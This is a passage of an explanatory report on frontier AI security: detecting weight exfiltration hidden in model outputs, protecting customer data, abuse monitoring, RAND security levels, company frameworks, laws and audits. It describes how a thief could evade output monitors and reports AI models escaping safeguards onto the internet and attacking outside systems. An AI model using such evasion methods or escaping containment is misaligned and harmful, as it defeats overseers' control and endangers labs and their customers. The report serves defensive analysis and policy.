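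The 200-fold figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit because it is relative to the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token. A thief could reach that rate only by sending gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief can hide up to 5 bits per word in normal-looking text. Compared with that, the remaining 0.1 bits or so per token would slow a thief by a factor of perhaps 40, which is still useful.

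The method's false alarm rate is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, but its main text gives 0.01%. For a service that generates a billion tokens a day, the first rate would mean fewer than 10 million false alarms a day, and the second would mean 100,000.

The method relies on a trustworthy verification server, logs that nobody can alter, and a sample the thief can't predict. It also assumes the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as encoding them in the timing of replies.

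How fast a thief could send out weights through the remaining 0.1 bits per token depends on how many servers the thief controls. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. A thief who controlled every reply could hide 40 megabits of data per second, enough to send out 1 TB in under three days. They chose this worst case because they want to verify international agreements, where the suspected smuggler may own the whole data centre. At the same speed per chip, a thief with a single eight-chip server would need about 158 years to send out the same amount.

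Cankaya and colleagues suggest removing the rounding differences so that the verifier could require an exact match. Inference already gives identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. They cite software published by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that makes a large model's output repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

A patient thief could also send so little data in each reply that no single reply looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence across many replies. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a number above 1 when a reply contains more suspicious mismatches than usual, and by a number below 1 when it doesn't. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. They prove that an honest server has at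 most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, however long it runs, provided its normal traffic stays like the traffic they used to set the thresholds.

They tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies in each test. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every theft, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. A simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' classifier caught none of these thefts and went off in every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

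The monitor did much worse when the thief knew the seed and changed only tokens that were nearly tied. It caught every stream from one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none from another at 0.030. An intruder who controls the server would probably know the seed, unless the company picks tokens on a different machine.

Leaking 1 TB at 0.03 bits per token would take about 270 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, which an eight-chip server could write in about half a second at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume. So neither volume caps nor this kind of monitoring can protect small secrets, including customers' files. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights on a stolen disk, such a key could be all they need to decrypt it.

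## How is customer data kept from those who do not need it?

The bandwidth caps that protect weights do little for customer data, because the files are much smaller. At 10 megabits per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes nine days, but a 10-megabyte file takes eight seconds. Ten megabytes is enough for one patient's medical file, or for more than 1,600 thousand-word conversations stored as plain text. Cutting the cap to a hundredth would raise the eight seconds to only 13 minutes, and a cap low enough to stop a thief would make uploads so slow that customers would give up on sending documents.

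Customers, billing programs and support staff use parts of the customer data all day, so a company can't keep it only in a few places that hardly anyone opens. It has to control who can see each record and avoid keeping records it doesn't need.

### One conversation, from upload to deletion

Suppose an accountant uploads a scan of a client's tax papers and asks a model to check them. Encryption protects the file in transit, but a program at the other end has to decrypt it, and that program may belong to a supplier. For API requests sent to its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, to decrypt the data within the region. The inference server and the safety classifiers then need the papers in readable form, but no employee has to see them at this stage. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator receives whatever the model sends and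 applies its own retention rules.

AI companies keep copies of customers' requests and the replies after the replies are sent. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and replies for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Some features store more, and an uploaded file stays until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set by the customer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the normal limit for API traffic. The billing program needs only the date, the size of the request and the price. Engineers looking for a fault mostly need error codes and timings, but it is easy to log the whole request by accident. In 2018 GitHub and Twitter each found that they had been writing some users' passwords into internal logs.

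Automated programs do the first round of abuse review, and people may read what the programs flag. For personal Claude accounts, Anthropic limits this access to designated members of its Trust & Safety team who need the conversation for their review. OpenAI shares some flagged content with outside firms that help it review, and says those firms' platforms keep samples only during the review. The programs make mistakes, so a reviewer could see harmless documents such as tax papers.

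If an accountant complains that a file upload failed, the support agent needs to know her plan, the file's size and the error message, but not her client's income. If the problem is in the file itself, the agent can request just-in-time access to that one file under the support case's number. The access ends when the case closes. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox also lets the customer approve or refuse an engineer's request for access.

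Whether the conversation can be used for training depends mostly on the type of account. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission. Since 2025, users of personal Claude accounts have had to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that, for users who agree, the company removes user IDs from chats before any review, filters sensitive data and gives access to a small number of training staff. In this example, removing the accountant's ID would leave her client's name in the papers, so the client's privacy would depend on the filter.

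Deleting a chat from a personal Claude account removes it from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. But Anthropic may keep flagged chats for two years and their safety scores for seven years. It keeps chats that users send as feedback for five years. Deleting a chat does not affect a model that has already trained on it.

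A court can override a deletion promise. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force until late September. The order didn't cover API customers with zero retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not store.

### Controls on individual records

The most basic control is to keep each customer's data separate. Each record carries its owner's ID, and the storage program rejects any request with a different ID. Mistakes in this separation can expose data even without an intruder or a dishonest employee. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. A company can limit the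 harm from such mistakes by encrypting each customer's data with a different key. A record sent to the wrong customer is then unreadable, unless the program has already decrypted it.

Masking replaces personal details with placeholders before staff or other programs see a record. A simple program can recognise a card number by its pattern, but names are harder because some are public and others private. OpenAI (2025) trained a model called Privacy Filter to tell a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details, and says it outperforms rival tools. Even if a filter removed every name, a description such as "the only dentist in the village" could still identify someone.

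Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows eligible customers each time an employee views their prompts or replies. Each entry identifies the message, the employee's team and the reason for access, which must be either a safety review or an incident affecting the customer. An entry doesn't name the employee and can take two business days to appear, so customers can use the log to question access but not to prevent it. The log also leaves out automated processing, uploaded files and everything typed into Claude's Enterprise chat product, which many of those customers' employees probably use for their work.

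Business customers of both companies can hold the encryption keys for some stored data. Withdrawing the key makes that data unreadable, even to a thief who copied it from the provider's disks. The provider still has to decrypt data while the model uses it. In rare cases, Anthropic re-encrypts harmful content outside the customer's key to preserve it for an investigation, and records this in the customer's log.

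Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and replies once it has answered, which leaves the least for a later intruder to steal. Even then, OpenAI may keep an encrypted cache of the model's calculations on the inference machines for up to 24 hours. It also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse so that a person can check them, because US law requires companies to report such material.

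The table compares the usual terms. The entries for Google and for ChatGPT's personal plans are based on what the companies published in 2025, and the terms may have changed since.

| Product | Used for training? | Usual retention | Who may read conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, training |
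| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; longer for some features | Authorised staff, for abuse, support and legal matters; contractors, for abuse only |
| Claude, personal plans | Only if the user agrees | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if used for training | Designated safety staff; a few training staff if the user agrees |
| Claude API | Only with explicit permission | Up to 30 days | Approved staff, for safety reviews and incidents |
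| Gemini app, personal accounts | Yes, unless the user turns off activity saving | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen | Reviewers, including contractors, who read a sample |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Only with permission | Set by the customer's administrator | Nobody outside the customer without permission |

All three companies give businesses better terms than they give individuals, and the strongest controls require an application or a special contract. A self-employed therapist with a personal subscription may enter more sensitive material than a bank's marketing department, but can't get a log of who read it or their own key to encrypt it.

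### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025 an attacker stole data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI had used to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. Jungco (2025) reported in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* that the attacker got in with a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but didn't give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

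The stolen data could include a user's name, email address, approximate location, browser, operating system, account IDs and referring website. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the attacker did not get chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI at first described the victims as API users. In December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in support tickets or logged in to the developer site, but it gave no total.

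OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, notified the people affected and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. It saw no need for users to change their passwords, but warned them about phishing. The warning was sensible because an email that quotes a developer's real account ID looks more like a message from OpenAI, and the developer may have valuable API keys.

OpenAI dropped Mixpanel, its analytics supplier, after a thief took customer data from it, but a replacement that received the same data could lose it in the same way. Analytics software has to tell visitors apart, and a random number for each visitor works as well for that as a name and email address. If OpenAI had sent only random numbers and browser details, the thief would have learned very little.

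Contracts protect customer data less directly. Anthropic requires vendors that hold its data to undergo independent security audits, and OpenAI has security rules for subcontractors. These rules should make a break-in less likely, but Cathedral Systems still reached Anthropic's customer contacts and account records through purchased software in October 2026.

### Reading conversations to catch misuse

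Keeping less customer data makes misuse harder to detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, and a monitor that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't connect them. It will also struggle to detect someone sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

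On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. It expected the rule to be unpopular and thought it could hurt its business. *Anthropic's Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that nobody at the company can read these conversations by default, that only a small set of approved reviewers can open them, for instance after an automated flag, and that reviewers can't alter the log of what they opened.

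In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an alternative in which conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. An automated program looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. The customer gets the full alert and can show OpenAI the conversations if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which sends flags to the customer and requires no review by Anthropic's staff. In November the 30-day rule was still the default for six models, but under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers could get zero retention on three of them until the new system was ready.

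Sending alerts to the customer works well if an outsider has stolen its credentials or one of its agents is misbehaving, because the customer wants to know, but badly if the customer is responsible for the problem. Even then, OpenAI learns the type of problem and can close the account. After written notice, it may also withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

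A hypothetical example shows why a provider might want programs to do most of the reading and people only a little. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily conversations involve serious misuse, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000. If the company suspended every flagged account, it would punish more than 100 innocent customers for each guilty one. If staff read every flagged conversation, they would read about 10,000 innocent ones a day.

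If a second program compared each flagged conversation with the account's past month and dismissed 98% of the false alarms, about 200 innocent conversations would remain for people to read, or one in 50,000. This comparison requires a stored record of that month. Human reviewers are still useful because they can clear innocent customers whom both programs misjudged.

The main objection is that the monitor becomes another privileged system, allowed to read every customer's conversations despite the separation between customers. An intruder who took over a monitor that stores conversations for 30 days could steal a month of them at once. With zero retention, the intruder could get only the conversations passing through at that moment. Someone who could change what the monitor looks for might search for a planned corporate takeover or a journalist's source. The answer could be a single "yes",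 which is too small for any limit on outbound traffic to catch.

A company can reduce this danger by giving the monitor read-only access, letting it send out only a fixed set of categories, and requiring two people to approve any change to those categories. Confidential computing could prove to customers which version of the monitor is running. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues for such methods in a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

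Storing each customer's conversations on that customer's own systems answers much of the objection, because an intruder then finds no central collection to steal. The monitor still has to decrypt whatever it reads, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer this arrangement only to businesses. Conversations on personal plans stay on the companies' systems, so the objection applies most strongly to them.

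## How much security do standards and laws require, and can outsiders check it?

AI companies chose most of the controls described so far themselves, and outsiders usually know about them only because the companies mentioned them. To judge the controls, an outsider needs to know which attackers they should stop and needs some evidence that they would.

### RAND's attackers and levels

The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024. It lists 38 ways to reach a model's weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, subverting the access system, bypassing it, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, intercepting data, breaking into buildings, compromising suppliers, and bribing or planting people. The methods range from tricking an employee to a military takeover.

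RAND then estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed by each route. It gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software a model runs on, and the most capable states more than 80%. These estimates are expert judgements, so they are better for deciding which routes to worry about than for predicting how often attackers will succeed.

RAND also defined five security levels. Each should probably stop one class of attacker, along with all the weaker ones.

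| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | What it asks of access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary off-the-shelf security |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights encrypted and kept on servers, with access only for authorised staff |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few central copies, short access lists, several approvals for each new copy, no access for third-party services |
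| SL4 | Leading state service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL3's rules, plus a 24-hour wait before changes to code that handles weights |
| SL5 | Top state service on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, and no alternative route to the encryption keys |

The column of sizes is outdated because it measures attacks in people, which made sense in 2024. About 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and no human attacker directed them. A gang of ten with capable agents might now manage hacking that RAND expected from a hundred people, though it still couldn't tap a country's phone network or protect its members from arrest. A company that built for SL3 may therefore have to resist SL4-level hacking from criminals, but probably not SL4-level spying.

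In 2024, RAND gave companies seven priorities: storing the weights in fewer places, authorising fewer people to access them, hardening the interfaces through which software reaches them, hiring outside testers, building several layers of defence, running a programme against insider threats and adopting confidential computing. None of the seven was widely implemented at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described versions of most of them, but these are the companies' own accounts.

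Companies could not fully meet SL5 in 2024 because some of the measures it needs weren't feasible yet. The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI and security specialists formed in 2025, has been turning RAND's outline into detailed specifications so that companies can plan for them. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to learn how much extreme security would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into physical security, which the attackers SL5 is meant to stop would certainly test.

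### What the companies promise

RAND said its security levels are guidelines and should not be treated as requirements. Companies refer to them, but commit to less than a quick reading suggests.

| Company | Attackers it says it guards against | Left out or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal gangs, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, and states that use unknown flaws |
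| OpenAI | Insiders, criminals, states | How strong an attacker its controls should stop |
| Google DeepMind | Insiders, well-resourced groups other than states | States |

Anthropic's entry describes its ASL-3 protections. According to rud.is, the company's August 2026 Risk Report still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws from the scope of those protections, and says no frontier developer can yet withstand them. ASL-3 probably falls a little short of SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. The excluded insiders may include some people at Anthropic's cloud partners.

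Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks developers would need security roughly in line with SL4, but it plans for its own protection to be at least as strong as ASL-3. If models could automate AI research, it thinks developers should be able to stop even a malicious chief executive from misusing them, but again it doesn't commit to achieving this alone.

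Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a fair argument against one company pausing by itself, but a weaker one against a company securing its weights by itself, because a thief who can't steal Claude is worse off unless a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal. Anthropic makes one firmer promise, to delay development if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained.

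Anthropic has also set a goal of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal. It hasn't published the list, so outsiders will have to take its word for whether it succeeded. Anthropic also warns in the roadmap that it can't guarantee how effective its security will be against future attackers. In the May 2026 version, it wrote that it might one day become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests it was still planning for that threat rather than claiming to be ready for it.

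OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties security to what a model can do. A model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. High capabilities trigger security controls, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, points out that the framework didn't yet specify the response to Critical ones. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI labeled Astra Critical for its hacking ability, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. It was already rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI seems to have worked out many of the safeguards for Critical models only as it approached that level.

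The newer requirements are stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In August it told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These rules mainly protect outsiders from OpenAI's models. Cutting off internet access also makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out of the cluster, but OpenAI doesn't say what class of thief the rules should stop.

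OpenAI's entry in the table comes from a spokesperson, who told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had warned for years of lax controls and argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* carries both accounts. The warnings go back to before late 2022 and mostly concern documents and code, so they don't show that anyone could take the weights today, but they do show that spending on protection against states doesn't guarantee it.

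Google DeepMind (2025) first attached recommended security levels to the company's capability thresholds. It recommended roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but the company thought the whole field would have to adopt that level. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, introduces "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. According to a review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. The reviewer welcomes the higher standard but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

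Anthropic looks the weakest of the three in the table partly because it is the most specific about its limits. If a company doesn't name any class of attacker, no one can show that it missed its target.

### What the law requires

No law in Europe or the United States appears to require a particular RAND security level. The EU requires companies to achieve adequate security, while California and New York mainly require them to write down their own rules and follow them.

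| Law | In force | Duty on weights | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Under the Code of Practice, five days for a serious security breach | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
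| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories have to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They also agree to keep a register of every device and place that stores weights, and to review who has access at least every six months, or to take equivalent measures.

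An earlier draft of the Code would have set a floor at SL3, but the final text lets each company define its own security goal. Two versions of a sample framework from METR reflect the change. *Safety Security Framework* requires at least SL3, while the August 2025 version, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), asks for security designed against threat actors. The later version also exempts models that are less capable than one already available with open weights, which is sensible because a thief could download the better model instead.

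The Code requires a security goal that covers insiders, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, may question Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 does cover employees without access to weight systems, and Anthropic could argue that this is enough. The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained the power to impose fines. Under the Act, it can fine a company just for ignoring a formal request or giving misleading answers, so it can learn things that a company wouldn't volunteer.

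California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from being changed or taken by insiders or outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both this law and the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises encryption, multifactor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs for access to weights, but doesn't specify which attackers these would stop. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

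The law makes some company claims enforceable, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the risk of a fine also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. For example, they might prefer a promise to review access regularly over one to review it every 30 days, because the first is much harder to break.

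SB 53 also has a large gap in incident reporting, because it counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A government that copied a model and quietly studied it might trigger no report in California. Under the EU Code, a serious breach that includes theft of weights is reportable even if nobody is hurt or killed. All of these reporting deadlines depend on the company noticing the incident, so they don't help with an undetected theft.

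The penalties differ widely in size. For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion, while a $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue. The American laws probably influence companies more through publicity, and through SB 53's protection for employees who report serious risks, than through fines.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits as well as disclosure. These audits will reveal more if the auditor tests the security itself than if it only checks that the company followed its written plan. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

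OpenAI has asked governments to do more. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, argues that governments should require developers, and the companies that run models for them, to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions to support independent assessments. A common requirement would suit a company that fears falling behind if it tightens security alone, but the paper doesn't specify how strict the requirement should be.

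### What a certificate leaves out

OpenAI supports its security claims with SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certification. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Type I covers the design of the controls on one date, and Type II also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification means that a company has a system for finding and managing security risks. Anthropic has a similar certificate, ISO 42001, for how it manages AI in general.

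These certificates help a bank check whether its supplier closes the accounts of people who leave. They don't establish that the company could stop a criminal gang, let alone a state, because the audits don't include attempted thefts. The company also chooses which systems the auditor examines. Since customers mostly ask about the product they are buying, a report may leave out the research cluster where the newest checkpoints are stored.

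Accountants usually check a sample, which works well for finding common mistakes but badly for rare ones. A thief needs only one improper access grant, but if 20 of 1,000 grants broke the rules, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none of them.

Records can mislead even when the people who keep them are honest. According to rud.is, traffic from companies that supplied Anthropic with human feedback ran from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Roughly 50,000 people exchanged about 133 million messages with the models in that time. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs showed nothing wrong. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse. An auditor who sent a few forbidden test requests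 through a supplier's account would probably have found the fault on the first day.

### What an auditor could measure

An auditor could publish the figures below to show how well the company limits access without revealing its network layout or telling an attacker where to start.

| Measure | How the auditor could check it | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with standing access to weights | Work backwards from every copy, and count people, programs and partner companies separately | People may have moved to temporary access that nobody ever refuses |
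| Share of services that authenticate callers | Send requests without a valid certificate and count the replies | 98% of 1,000 services leaves 20, and one may be a route to the weights |
| Time to revoke access | Declare a credential stolen without warning, and time how long it keeps working | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Red-team results | Read the testers' full report, including their budget, how far they got and when staff noticed | The company may have hired weak testers or kept them away from weak systems |

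An auditor who tests how quickly revoked credentials stop working should publish the longest time as well as the median. Suppose 19 of 20 tested credentials stop working within ten minutes, but the last still works three months later because an old server never checks for cancellations. The median is under ten minutes and looks excellent, but an intruder would use the credential that still works.

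Red-team results are the closest thing to a direct test, but failed attacks are limited evidence of security. If ten independent teams try to reach the weights and all fail, each team's true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about one time in twenty. Companies also can't hire a team that resembles a thousand state employees with a billion dollars, so for SL4 and SL5 the auditor would have to assume that the intruder gets past the first defences and start the test inside the network.

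An audit also has to test the company's security, and not every outside evaluation does. Before it deployed Astra, OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such an evaluation can show that a model would be dangerous if stolen, but it doesn't measure how hard the model would be to steal.

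Anthropic has written unusually good rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the trust that helps choose its directors asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The yearly compliance review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures worked.

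In a three-week test in early 2026, a METR employee attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. In a statement reported in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI said it had increased its bug bounties, with up to $172,000 for exceptional findings, and would have Cathedral Systems attack its defences. Bounties are good for finding individual flaws but are a poor measure of security, because nobody knows how many people looked and found nothing.

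Employees can also provide evidence about a company's security, though the company can ignore them. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models attacked outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that models came out on time. An auditor who interviewed staff privately might have heard the same warning before the attacks.

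### Does publishing the results help attackers?

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping security details secret. A thief who knew the exact cap on outbound traffic could stay just below the level that sets off an alarm. Even a general figure can help thieves, who would probably target a company with 400 privileged accounts before one with 40.

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if its design fell into enemy hands, as long as the key didn't. The same reasoning supports publishing that a company uses hardware keys and two-person authorisation, which should work against a thief who knows about them, but it doesn't support publishing a list of the systems that still lack them.

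Anthropic's August report is an example of how a company might decide which security details to publish. It gives the share of internal traffic that each of its monitors reads, which is as low as 0.2% for the kind of traffic in which its models' break-ins happened. These figures let outsiders see a serious weakness and press Anthropic to fix it. The report leaves out the simple ways to switch the monitoring off, which would mainly help someone trying to avoid being watched, including a future model trained on the report.

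The same report is less helpful on model weights. It lists ten controls and redacts the caveats on six of them without saying which six. A reader can't tell whether two-person approval, for example, has an exception large enough to make it worthless. Anthropic could have said how many people each exception covers, or that none lets one person copy a whole model, without revealing how to use the exceptions.

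The case against secrecy is that nobody can test a claim they can't see, and the person who decides what to withhold is often the one the truth would embarrass. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi is grateful for how much Anthropic disclosed, some of it alarming, but his favourable verdict assumes that the company isn't silently omitting the worst. Readers can't check that assumption by reading the company's own report more carefully.

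On balance, companies should publish the class of attacker they aim to stop, the number of accounts that can reach weights, and the overall results of attack exercises. Foreign intelligence services can probably find out most of this anyway, while customers and legislators can't. Exact traffic caps and unfixed flaws should stay confidential, but an independent auditor should see them and say publicly whether they contradict the company's claims. SB 53 leaves room for this by letting developers redact their published documents for security reasons, though they must describe and justify what they removed as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

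## What does tighter access cost, and is it worth paying?

A company may know how to limit access to its weights but put off the work because the engineers who could do it are busy with products and research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both moved many people to security, and their accounts offer some idea of what they gave up to do so.

### What the companies have disclosed

In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. If all 150 engineers spent three months on this work, Anthropic gave up about 37 person-years of product work, plus whatever the delayed features would have earned.

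OpenAI acted later and more abruptly. In August an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one source in a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and kept many research workloads off until it could move them to better-isolated environments. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

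A second pause followed in late September, after a model got past the new safeguards and onto the internet. It may have lasted about a month, since by 23 October OpenAI was writing about resuming frontier training (*Securing our frontier model training environment*).

Only some of these costs come from limiting access.

| Cost | Size | Share that comes from limiting access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reassigned engineers | About 150 | Some; they also worked on reliability |
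| Anthropic's paused features | Most new ones | Some, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's reassigned engineers | A quarter of production engineers, according to one source | Unclear; they worked on security infrastructure in general |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks | Some; OpenAI also used the time to extend its monitoring |
| OpenAI's paused workloads | "A significant number" in mid-August | Most; they were waiting for stronger isolation |
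| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% of the inference computing that it monitors | None; the monitors watch what agents do but don't reduce what they can reach |

Nobody appears to have measured how much these changes reduced research output. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure, and Anthropic gives no estimate. The effect would be hard to isolate because better models were speeding up the same researchers at the same time. Research output is also hard to measure, since one good idea can be worth more than many finished experiments.

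A company could at least record how long people wait. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to access requests, the company loses 250 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 31 people. It could also introduce a restriction in half its teams first and compare how many experiments each half completes.

### Did OpenAI put speed first?

OpenAI's staff had asked for tighter security long before the company paused anything. Reuters reported that some who raised it with top leaders and the board came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

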